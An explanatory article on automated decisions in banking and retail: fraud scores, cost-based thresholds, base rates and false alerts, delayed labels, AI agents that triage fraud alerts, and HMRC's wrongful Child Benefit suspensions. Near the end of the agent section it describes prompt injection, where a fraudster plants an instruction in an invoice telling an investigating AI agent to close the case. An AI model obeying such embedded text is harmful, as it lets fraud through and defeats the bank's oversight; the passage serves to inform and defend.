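# Fraud detection, chatbots and AI assistants in everyday services: where automated decisions need human oversight

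## What do automated systems in everyday services decide?

Automated decision-making in consumer services means using software to make decisions that employees used to make, such as whether a card payment should go through or whether a shop owes a customer a refund. Banks, retailers, airlines and public agencies use it mainly because software can process more cases than any staff could read. The software ranges from a single written rule to AI agents, which use a language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) to produce text and take actions through other software. Human oversight means any arrangement that lets a person check, correct or stop such a system.

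### One customer's day

When a customer buys a coat online, her bank has to approve or refuse the payment while she waits at the checkout, so no employee looks at it first. A fraud model uses information such as the amount, the shop, her device and her usual spending to calculate a fraud score, which expresses how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. If the score is above a certain level, the bank's system blocks the payment. Bank of Ireland said in a statement to The Irish Times that AI-powered scam detection had assessed about 2.9 million customer transactions. If the system blocks a genuine payment, the customer goes without the coat and the shop may lose the sale. If it allows a payment by a thief who has her card number, the money is gone, and payment rules determine whether the bank, the shop or the customer bears the loss.

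A customer asks a shop's chatbot to refund a pair of shoes. The shop runs the chatbot, often on another company's software, and decides what it can do. Some chatbots can only explain the returns policy, while others are connected to the order and payment systems and can approve the refund and send the money within seconds. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) points out that a retailer may well be comfortable with an agent that checks the status of an order and still want to assess separately a feature that requests refunds. Wrongly refusing a refund leaves the customer out of pocket until somebody corrects the mistake, while wrongly approving one costs the shop money. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law*, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, holds a business responsible for its AI agent just as it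 would for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent.

In the evening she tells an AI assistant to find and book her a flight to Lisbon. A technology company runs the assistant, not her bank or the airline, and the assistant acts on her behalf. Meta launched one such product, Muse, in the UK in November 2026. These assistants can compare fares and fill in a booking form in minutes, but the permissions she has given and payment rules determine whether hers can also pay without asking. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the consumer group Which?, Downes attributes the scarcity of fully autonomous shopping agents in the UK largely to rules that require "active consent" at the point of sale.

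If an AI assistant buys a ticket for the wrong day, the customer bears the loss at first, and it is less clear who should compensate them than when a shop's own chatbot makes a mistake. Downes found no settled answer for cases where a general assistant such as ChatGPT points a shopper to a fraudulent retailer. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, has asked firms to weigh the liabilities they could take on by accepting payments instructed by an AI agent. Consumers are also wary of letting AI buy things for them. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) quotes a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order.

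### Rules, scores and agents

A fixed rule is a condition that someone has written down in advance, such as "refuse any refund request that arrives more than 30 days after delivery". Anyone who can read the rule can predict the result. Even a rule this simple can count as automated decision-making. In its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes the view that a system needs neither AI nor a complex algorithm to come within the law on automated decisions.

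Developers train a fraud model on many past payments, each labelled as fraudulent or genuine. The training program finds the combinations of features that went with fraud, so nobody writes the conditions by hand. The most common type of model in UK finance is gradient boosting, which made up 32% of the AI uses that firms reported for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Gradient boosting builds small decision trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. In a fraud model, it adds up the trees' outputs to produce a score.

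A bank's system blocks a transaction with a score of 0.93 only if that score is above a threshold that someone at the bank has chosen. The ICO also separates scores from decisions. In one of its examples, an insurer's software infers from drivers' social media posts how safely they drive and converts the result into a risk score. The score is profiling, and the automated decision is the premium that the insurer bases on it. The distinction matters for oversight because an auditor could find nothing wrong with the model and still miss a threshold that stops far too many honest customers.

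An AI agent works through steps that nobody has fully specified in advance. To deal with the shoes, the language model reads the customer's message and issues a tool call, an instruction to other software, to look up her order. It then compares the delivery date with the returns policy and issues another tool call to refund her. If the lookup had found no order, the model might have asked the customer a question instead. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, an ICO blog, distinguishes chatbots that mainly respond to prompts from agents that act on someone's behalf. A chatbot without tools can still do harm by giving wrong information, but only if the customer or an employee acts on it. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a review of how AI could change retail finance by 2030, reports that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that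 take them.

Most services combine several components. A shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds, a fraud model to check each request, and a fixed rule to send anything above £100 to an employee. It is therefore more useful to ask which component settled the outcome, and whether anyone could have changed it, than to ask whether "the AI" made the decision.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a legitimate payment, account or claim that a system treats as fraudulent, and a false negative is a fraud that it lets through. With a given model, a bank that lowers its threshold for flagging fraud catches more of it but also stops more honest customers.

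Overall accuracy is a poor guide to either error, because fraud is rare. In Ireland the base rate, the share of payments that are fraudulent, was about one in 10,000 in 2025, according to central bank data in The Irish Times. At that rate, software that approved every payment would be right 99.99% of the time and catch no fraud. Anyone judging a fraud system therefore needs a separate count of each error.

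Refunds involve much the same trade-off, between wrongly refusing claims and wrongly paying them. Booking the flight fits this pattern less well. An assistant may book the right route on the wrong day, or favour an airline that pays the assistant's maker a commission, and no one could adjust a threshold to reduce one mistake at the expense of the other.

### Where a person can come in

In prior review, a person examines an automated decision before it takes effect. The reviewer need not work for the firm and can be the customer, as when an assistant shows her a flight and waits for her to confirm. Lewis Silkin reports that respondents to the UK regulators' work on consumers and AI regarded approval before action, spending limits and clear "off" switches as essential. Prior review causes delay, which is tolerable when booking a flight but much less so when people are queuing to pay for groceries.

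In monitoring, a person follows a system's results across many cases and has the power to stop it. If the share of blocked payments triples overnight after a model update, for example, a fraud team that sees the jump can go back to the old version without examining any individual payment. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants from banks and insurers said AI agents challenge the idea of keeping a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. These firms have an interest in fewer manual checks, though their practical point about speed and volume is hard to dispute. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of an expert group convened by the Bank suggested "circuit breakers" for some higher-risk uses. These are preset controls that halt a system when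 something goes wrong.

Monitoring also seems to be the weakest part of current practice. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that financial firms reported stronger controls before deploying AI than afterwards. Even good monitoring will miss some individual mistakes, because one wrongly refused refund barely changes an average.

That customer depends on appeal, in which someone affected by a decision asks a person to examine it after it has taken effect. With a chatbot, the route to an appeal usually begins with a handoff, the transfer of a customer from the automated system to a human employee. A handoff can also happen before the customer complains. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm, praised by the FCA, whose chatbot uses a live list of signs of vulnerability to flag customers who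 may need a human adviser. However, people who act on financial advice from a general-purpose AI tool have no recourse if it turns out badly, and only 40% of consumers realise this, according to the same article.

### How common are these systems?

The most detailed UK figures concern finance. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that in 2024, 75% of financial firms used AI, 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making, and 2% of those automated uses were fully autonomous. These figures come from a 2024 survey that the Bank of England ran with the FCA, which 118 firms answered. The survey's original wording differs from the ICO's in important ways.

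The Bank's 2% is a share of all AI uses. That is nearly 4% of the uses with automated decisions, which is still small. The 55% is a bigger problem because the Bank counted every use with "some degree of automated decision-making". About a quarter of these were semi-autonomous systems, designed to leave critical or ambiguous decisions to human oversight. The ICO's own definition covers only significant decisions that are solely automated, meaning that no trained person with authority to change the outcome considers the facts before it takes effect. The share of AI uses that meet this definition is therefore probably much lower than 55%.

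The Bank of England published a newer edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI. The rise from 75% is hard to interpret because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions both changed. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. A government survey from early 2025, cited in the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, found that only 21% of finance and real-estate firms used AI. Larger firms adopt AI earlier, so differences in which firms responded may explain much of the gap between the two surveys.

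The 2026 edition adds detail on agents, drawn from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. DIGIT reports that 80% used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The categories overlap because one firm can run several types of agent. The 2% is a share of firms, whereas the 2% from 2024 is a share of AI uses, so the matching figures don't show that nothing changed.

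Estimates of how many firms automate customer service depend heavily on what the survey asks. In the same survey, 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% had or planned agents for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports that 69% of firms were running or piloting customer service and support assistants, based on a survey of more than 1,500 senior executives in 11 regions by Finastra, a company that sells software to banks. Because the 69% includes pilots and assistants that may only answer questions, the 9% figure is more informative about the decisions that matter most to customers.

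Estimates of autonomy differ even more. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to Banking Dive. This is consistent with the Bank's 2% if "autonomy" includes agents that act alone within fixed limits and "broad autonomy" does not. The two organisations also surveyed different firms.

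All these counts depend on which systems organisations label "decision support". Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO observes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" instead, and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because so many systems keep some human involvement. That inference holds only if the involvement is meaningful. Two banks could use the same fraud model in different ways. At one, an investigator opens each alert (a case the system flags for action or human review), phones the customer and often releases the payment. At the other, an employee confirms several hundred blocks per shift with one click each. Both banks can truthfully report that a person makes the decision, yet the clicks at the second bank may well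 fail the legal test of meaningful human involvement. The FCA appears to have such cases in mind, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* lists human oversight that is more than a box-ticking exercise among its examples of good practice.

The ICO cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and cover all kinds of AI, including tools that make no decisions about people, so they do not establish how often organisations check automated decisions about individuals. In the public sector, central government departments and their arm's-length bodies must publish details of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions with public effect, whether or not an official signs off the result. The register of these tools, which does not cover banks,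 shops or airlines, held more than 100 systems by November 2025, including tools for detecting welfare fraud and scoring the risk of Universal Credit claims.

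## How does a fraud system decide to block a payment or freeze an account?

Suppose the coat in the earlier example costs €200. Between the customer's click and the shop's confirmation, the bank's software collects data about the payment, checks it against fixed rules and uses a trained model to produce a fraud score. It then approves the payment, blocks it or holds it for an analyst.

### From data to a score

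The software considers the amount, the shop, the device, the time, the customer's location, her usual spending and her recent activity, such as the number of payments on the card in the past hour. Some banks also look at how she behaves on the page. In Banker & Tradesman's *AI Agent Shoppers Challenge Lenders’ Fraud-Fighting Tools, Experts Say*, Shinn, the chief information officer of the US group Hometown Financial, mentions typing rhythm, mouse movements and activity across channels. Such data help expose bots that test stolen cards, but a bank may also block a customer's own AI shopping assistant because it is a bot too.

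For a bank transfer, the software also needs information about the payee. In Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, the paying bank queries a central directory before each transfer. The directory returns the receiving account's type and age, its payment counts for the last 90 days and 12 months, any fraud markers from other banks, and open reports. In *PixSim*, a simulator of Pix, the paying bank can see nothing else about the receiving account when it decides (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026).

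Rules deal with the clearest cases. A bank might refuse every payment from a card that its owner has reported stolen, whatever the score. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI* compares older, purely rule-based systems to digital checklists and describes today's systems as hybrids of rules, predictive models and other tools. A bank can add a rule quickly and explain it easily, but a thief who learns that a rule stops payments above €500 can spend €490.

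The trained model handles every case the rules don't decide. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) used gradient boosting with 300 decision trees, each at most six checks deep. One tree might check whether the device is new and then whether the card has been used at this shop before. Each path through a tree ends in a small positive or negative number, and a standard formula converts the total from all 300 trees into a score between 0 and 1. For example, a total of −3 becomes a score of about 0.05.

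The chance of fraud at that score is often below 5%. Because fraud is so rare, developers may give each fraudulent example extra weight in training. In Sharma's model, one fraud counted as much as about 770 legitimate payments. The extra weight helps the model pick up patterns of fraud, but it also inflates the scores. Of the 103,165 test payments that Sharma's basic model scored between 0.2 and 0.8, only 184 (0.18%) were fraudulent. A bank can correct the inflation through calibration, which means adjusting the scores so that about 5% of payments with a score of 0.05 turn out to be fraud. Without calibration, the bank can still use the scores to rank payments by suspicion, but not in a calculation that needs a real probability.

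A model that looks at one payment at a time can also miss a group of accounts working together. Banks therefore build graphs, networks in which accounts, devices or shops are points and payments are the lines between them. Software can use a graph to count how many different people have sent money to an account and give the model that number as another input. To test this, Sharma planted 40 invented fraud rings in the data, each with five accounts and six fraudulent transfers. Of the 39 planted transfers in the test set, the basic model caught 30 and the version with graph data caught all 39.

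That test was easier than real detection because transfers from the same ring could appear in both the training data and the test data. The graph version caught 88.4% of the other frauds in the dataset, slightly fewer than the basic model's 89.2%. Sharma also tried an anomaly signal, which measures how far a payment departs from normal ones, but it did not improve the overall ranking of payments either. Extra inputs seem to help mainly with the kinds of fraud they suit.

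### Approve, review or block

Banks rarely rely on a single threshold, according to *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026). With two thresholds, the system approves payments scoring below the lower one, blocks those scoring above the upper one and sends everything in between to an analyst.

An analyst can stop a fraudulent transfer only if she reviews the alert in time. Under the Pix rules, a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, and a transfer that nobody has reviewed by then goes through. In a simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues that used one fixed set of thresholds, 52% of alerts expired before review. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours to match the times when alerts arrive cut the share to 2%. A bank could instead refuse every payment that its analysts don't reach, but that would also block payments from honest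 customers.

Declining a payment affects only that payment. If the bank declines the customer's payment for the coat, she can try another card, and her next payment is scored separately. A freeze applies to the account or the person, so it also stops payments that nobody has reason to suspect, including her rent and perhaps her wages. Brazil has measures that apply to single payments and others that apply to clients. A receiving bank can hold a suspicious incoming payment for up to 72 hours. Since September 2025, a bank that marks one of its own clients for involvement in fraud must reject every Pix transfer to or from that client, except returns of money. The marking lasts five years. New rules in September 2026 let clients contest it and get a decision within seven days.

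The evidence for a freeze is usually a pattern of events, such as a new device, a changed password and three transfers to new payees within an hour. One odd payment may be enough to justify declining it, but it is weak evidence of who controls the account.

### Deriving the threshold

To work out where a bank should set its threshold, suppose that p is a well-calibrated probability that a payment is fraudulent, L is the loss if the bank approves a fraudulent payment, and C is the cost if it blocks a legitimate one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

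If the bank approves the payment, it loses L with probability p, so the expected cost is pL. If it blocks the payment, it incurs C with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Blocking is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + L)

This is a special case of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, a rule from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001).

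For the coat, a missed fraud costs €200 (L). If wrongly blocking the payment costs €10 (C), the threshold is a fraud probability of 10/210, or 4.8%. The bank should therefore block the payment even when it is 95% sure that the customer is genuine, because one missed fraud costs as much as 20 wrongly blocked payments.

The threshold depends heavily on what the bank includes in C. Ten euros might cover the bank's lost fee and a phone call, but not the customer's time, her embarrassment at a till or the discount that ended while she was looking for another card. If those cost her €40, C becomes €50 and the threshold rises to 50/250, or 20%. A bank that ignores her €40 will block every payment with a fraud probability between 4.8% and 20%, even though these blocks cost the bank and the customer together more than they save.

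Published values for C are mostly guesses. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a programming tutorial on card fraud, assumes that refusing a legitimate payment costs 10 and counts this in the firm's own results. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that a wrong block does the customer R$50 of harm, plus 2% of the payment. For an average Pix transfer of R$414, that puts the threshold at about 12% if a missed fraud costs the full amount. Banks may have little incentive to find better figures. In *Fraud in the Age of AI*, a survey for FICO, which sells fraud software, reducing inconvenience to customers came last among the investment priorities of 202 fraud professionals.

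Leaving the customer's losses out of L has the opposite effect. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and the euro area's central bank (ECB), customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, against 38% for cards. The average fraudulent transfer was €2,155. With C at €10 and the whole amount as L, the threshold is just under 0.5%. If the bank counts only its own 15% of the loss, about €323, the threshold rises to 3%, and it would approve suspicious transfers that it would have stopped if all the money had been its own. Rules that make banks repay scam victims change this calculation. In these examples, a bank that considers only its own costs blocks too many card payments and too few transfers.

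The same method gives the two thresholds for review. Suppose that a review costs €2 and is always correct. For the coat, with C at €10, reviewing is cheaper than approving when p is above 2/200, or 1%, and cheaper than blocking when p is below 80%. If C is €50, the upper limit rises to 96%, so the bank would send analysts many payments it would otherwise have blocked. In practice the range for review is narrower, because reviewers make mistakes and waiting inconveniences customers.

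Mistakes in either direction cost more with a freeze than with a single payment. If cutting off an honest customer would cost €1,000 in total and leaving a thief in control of the account would cost another €3,000, the threshold for freezing is a 25% probability of fraud. A bank that freezes accounts at the same threshold it uses to decline a payment for a coat has probably left out the harm a freeze does to customers.

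### Why most alerts are false

Even a good system raises mostly false alerts when fraud is rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, which is about the rate in the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). A system that catches 90% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones would raise 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are fraud, would be 8.3%, so more than nine in ten alerts would concern honest customers.

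To reach a precision of 50% without missing more fraud, the bank would have to cut the share of legitimate payments it wrongly flags from 0.1% to 0.009%. Blocking can still be worthwhile when precision is low. If each fraud costs €200, blocking all 1,090 flagged payments prevents €18,000 in losses. If each wrong block costs the bank €10, its total cost is €10,000, so it comes out ahead. If the cost per wrong block is €50, the total is €50,000, and the bank and its customers together would have been better off with no blocks.

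The base rate also varies widely between kinds of payment. The table shows how the same imaginary system, which catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate payments, would perform at the 2024 fraud rates that the EBA and ECB reported by number of payments.

| Kind of payment | Frauds per million | Frauds caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers | 20 | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
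| Card payments in person | 30 | 27 | 1,000 | 2.6% |
| All card payments | 150 | 135 | 1,000 | 11.9% |
| Remote card payments, mainly online | 680 | 612 | 999 | 38.0% |

A bank that used one threshold for all payments would thus be right far more often about online shopping than about transfers. However, the official rates exclude frauds that banks stopped, so both the share of fraud among screened payments and the precision must be higher than in the table.

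"False positive rate" can mean either the 0.1% of legitimate payments that a system flags or the 91.7% of alerts that are false. A third of respondents to the FICO survey called their false positive rate high or very high, but this is hard to interpret without knowing which rate they meant.

### Why performance is hard to know

The worked example assumes that someone knows which 100 payments were fraudulent, but nobody knows this on the day of the payments. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long it took to block compromised cards in a real system. Only 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and it took a week to ten days to block a large majority. On the day of the first fraud alone, 78% of the accounts had at least two further payments.

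Confirming that a payment was legitimate takes even longer. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) explains that a bank can learn of a fraud as soon as a customer complains, but can only treat a payment as legitimate after a fixed period without a complaint. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label a "blind period" and estimates that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or more. Bank of Ireland told The Irish Times that it now closes more than four in five card disputes within three days, but this removes only part of the delay because a dispute begins only when a customer notices something wrong.

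Research by the Central Bank of Ireland found that 38% of fraud victims never tell their bank or any authority. Unless the bank discovers these frauds another way, it labels the payments as legitimate, and the next model learns that such payments are normal.

Blocked payments leave a different gap. If the bank refuses the payment for the coat, nobody can later dispute it and show that it was fraudulent, because it never happened. Some honest customers will phone to complain, but others will use another card. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 wrongly blocked customers in the worked example complain. The bank would see 50 mistakes in 1,090 blocks and might conclude that 95% of its blocks were correct, when 92% were wrong.

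This gap is more damaging than delay. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that when labels arrive late for reasons unrelated to the model or the outcome, estimates of the model's performance are only out of date. But if the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive, the estimates are biased, and waiting longer won't correct them.

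A partial remedy is to have an analyst investigate a random sample of payments, including some that the system would have approved or blocked automatically, and determine whether each was fraudulent. Deng shows that even this cannot establish the current error rate without a further assumption. Two banks could have identical records up to today, even if all of today's automatic decisions are correct at one bank and wrong at the other. Nobody could tell the banks apart from their records, because the records don't yet show which of today's payments were fraudulent.

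Deng proposes that managers state in advance how quickly they think the error rate could rise, and add an allowance to the estimated rate for the age of their evidence. If the audited cases are 30 days old on average and the error rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the allowance is 0.3 points. The system may act alone only where the estimated error rate plus this allowance stays below a limit, and analysts decide the remaining cases. In tests on three financial-crime datasets with simulated audits, this approach automated between 67% and 84% of cases. Those figures assume that the error rate doesn't change over time, which is optimistic when criminals are trying to raise it.

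Criminals can watch which payments succeed and adjust. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes fraudsters who use the blind period to change their methods while keeping the statistical profile of ordinary payments. According to PYMNTS's *Fraudsters Leave Patterns, and AWS Wants AI to Follow Them*, fraudsters can now assemble attacks from commercial software and alter them faster than banks can rewrite a conventional rule. The article relies on an executive at Amazon's cloud business, which sells to banks, but the problem is familiar. A model trained on last spring's fraud may miss much of the current fraud, even if it performs very well on last spring's data.

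### When the victim makes the payment herself

In an authorised scam, a criminal persuades the victim to send the money, for example by pretending to be the victim's bank. The EBA and ECB found that such manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. In card fraud, by contrast, criminals gave the payment order themselves for about 90% of the value. In Ireland, authorised scams rose from 45.6% of credit transfer fraud in 2024 to 67.2% in 2025.

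A thief with a stolen card number usually differs from its owner in some way that software can measure. He may use an unfamiliar device, connect from another country or type at a different speed. In an authorised scam, the victim makes the payment herself, using her own phone at home and the correct password, so most of the data that would expose a thief make her payment look safe.

Extra identity checks don't solve this, because she passes them. EU law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, with at least two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. Card payments with this authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it, but authenticated credit transfers had higher rates than unauthenticated ones. The EBA and ECB think this is probably because banks apply the checks to riskier transfers, so the figures don't show that the checks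 increase fraud. The EBA (2025) said that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was meant to stop, but that preventing fraudsters from manipulating payers will require other measures.

The amount is also a weak clue. In 2024, the average fraudulent card payment was €76, about twice the ordinary average of €36, but the average fraudulent credit transfer was €2,155, well below the ordinary €5,370. Large business payments raise the average for ordinary transfers, so a bank learns more by comparing a transfer with the same customer's past ones. Even then, a customer may send an unusual sum to a new payee for a legitimate reason, such as buying a used car.

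A phone call to the customer is also much less useful when she is being scammed. Unlike someone whose card number has been stolen, she will confirm that she made the payment, and the scammer may have told her what to answer. An analyst has to find out why she is paying, which takes longer than checking that the payment is hers.

The best remaining evidence often concerns the payee, such as an account that is only days old and has received money from several strangers. The paying bank sees little of this evidence, and it has to act quickly because it is usually too late by the time a victim realises what has happened. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a case from Brazil's central bank in which R$863,000 from five victims passed through four layers of accounts in under five hours. The first accounts forwarded the money within two to four minutes. In 2025, Brazil's recovery scheme returned only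 9% of the value in the fraud claims it accepted.

### AI agents that investigate alerts

Since most alerts are false, software that can examine them would be useful to banks. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes this task for money-laundering alerts. A language model receives the alert, the rules or scores behind it and information about the customer. It must then judge whether the activity has an innocent explanation or needs either further monitoring or a full investigation.

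People disagree about how much authority to give the agent. In PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, Nadig, a co-founder of the software company Flagright, says agents can gather evidence for an analyst and cut the time per alert from about five minutes to one. He also recommends letting agents close low-risk alerts on their own. The Amazon executive quoted earlier thinks human analysts should keep the final decision.

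Starling Bank in the UK uses an AI agent that does more than prepare files for analysts. It investigates a money-laundering alert, writes up the reasons and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts*. The bank has not disclosed how much people review those decisions or how many false positives there are, and speed alone doesn't show that the decisions are good.

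*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None reported the time or money needed for each decision, and none tested whether the model's stated probabilities were reliable. One of the most detailed studies assessed the evidence and logic of 500 card-fraud investigations, but it didn't test what happens when a criminal tries to mislead the AI agent.

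Sharma asked the more basic question of whether an agent makes better decisions than the score it starts from. The data were 6.4 million synthetic transactions, 0.13% of them fraudulent, from PaySim, a simulator based on patterns in a real mobile money service. The simulated data made detection look too easy at first, because the change in the sender's balance exactly matched the transaction amount in almost all of the fraudulent transactions but only about a fifth of the legitimate ones. On a measure of ranking where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.998 with the balances included and 0.768 after Sharma removed them.

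The agent used Llama 3.3 70B, an older language model from Meta. It could call four tools, which returned the transaction details, the fraud score and the features that contributed most to it, the links between accounts, and the most similar past fraudulent and legitimate payments. After consulting at least two of these, it had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and give its reasons. Sharma tested it on 60 difficult cases with fraud scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent.

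The agent was right in 39 cases (65.0%), while labeling every score of 0.5 or more as fraud was right in 43 (71.7%). In the eight cases where the two disagreed, the agent corrected a mistake twice and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one six times. The sample is too small to show that the agent is worse, since two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about 29% of the time, but it also gives no sign that the agent is better. The agent's written reasons were often coherent even when its answer was wrong.

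In one of the errors, the agent labelled a fraudulent transaction "not fraud". The transaction sent 411,567 to an account that had an opening balance of zero and had received money from nine different senders. Its score was 0.677. The agent listed the score as its strongest evidence and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious, but it chose "not fraud" because the closest past case was legitimate. In all eight disagreements, the agent overruled a score above 0.5 for the same reason.

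The agent never chose "escalate", so Sharma wrote a routing rule afterwards. The rule sends a case to a person if the agent chooses "escalate", or if it disagrees with the classifier and the score is clear (0.35 or below, or 0.65 or above). Otherwise the agent's answer stands. The rule sent two of the 60 cases to a person, and the agent had been wrong in both. Of the other 58, the agent was right in 39 (67.2%), while the classifier would have been right in 41. Sharma designed the rule after looking at these same cases, so it would need a test on new ones before any bank relied on it.

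Sharma tested only one language model, with one set of instructions, in a single run, and a newer model might weigh the evidence better. But Sharma also identifies a limitation that a better model wouldn't fix: all four tools drew on the same data as the classifier. An agent that read the customer's messages to her bank, or a seller's invoice, would have evidence that isn't reflected in the score.

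The agent would also read text that a criminal may have written. A fraudster could put an instruction in an invoice to close the case, an attack known as prompt injection. Gabani cites a public competition in which such attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models tested, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% per attempt. Even at these low rates, a fraudster who can submit a hundred invoices could succeed.

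## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged, and to those whose fraud is missed?

A shopper whose card payment is wrongly blocked can usually try another card, but a parent whose benefit is wrongly stopped may have no other money, and may have to prove she did nothing wrong before the payments start again. Between August and October 2025, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had left the country. About 60% of them were still entitled to the money.

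### How travel records stopped the payments

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but after the first claim HMRC may have no contact with a family until the child turns 16. If the family moves abroad without reporting it, the payments can continue for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC used travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to try to find these families.

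The system matched data using a fixed rule, not a machine-learning model trained on past fraud. HMRC gave the Home Office claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office checked these against its flight records and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) nonetheless labels the case an AI incident because the system automatically tracked and flagged people. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided to suspend payments. The AI label might lead readers to look for a faulty model, but the faults lay in the travel data and in what HMRC did with the matches.

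Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office before departure, so the records include people who cancel or miss their flights. The UK doesn't collect border control data on people leaving, which would show who actually left. The 2025 rollout also used only flight data. If a family flew to France and came home by ferry, the Home Office had a record of the departure but none of the return. The same happened to families who flew out of Belfast, landed in Dublin on the way back and drove home across the border. Some travel records belonged to someone else.

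*'Deeply troubling'*, by The Detail, the Northern Irish news site that exposed the problem alongside the Guardian, describes several of the people affected. One woman had planned to attend a wedding in Norway that never took place. Another was in intensive care with sepsis when she had supposedly emigrated. HMRC claimed that Tina Pearson, a single parent in east Yorkshire, had moved to Spain, although she had no passport and had never been there.

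HMRC knew that the travel data could not prove where anyone lived. In a 2024 pilot with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, experienced staff first checked the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. This check cleared 527 of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants and found 2,245 of them (61%) ineligible, a higher rate than in its other Child Benefit investigations.

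Before the national rollout, HMRC dropped the PAYE check, which helped show whether a claimant still had a job in the UK, from the start of the process for stopping payments. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Employees made this decision at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. No senior official had overall responsibility for the scheme.

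The Home Office also accidentally matched claims against five years of travel data instead of the 12 months used in the pilot, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, some parents came under suspicion for absences that ended before their child was born.

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week at first, then expanded quickly from mid-September. It tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented but had no direct measure of how claimants were faring, so the main warning was a rise in phone calls. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act. The following week it opened 5,240 new enquiries, the most of any week, and did not stop until the end of the month.

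### What parents had to prove

HMRC suspended the payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and wrote to the parent, giving her a month to prove that she lived in the UK. HMRC asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records. Parents who had supposedly travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) also received a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC had lengthened the form from 14 questions in the pilot to identify people who could keep the benefit abroad under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but sent it to everyone flagged for travel to those countries without testing it first.

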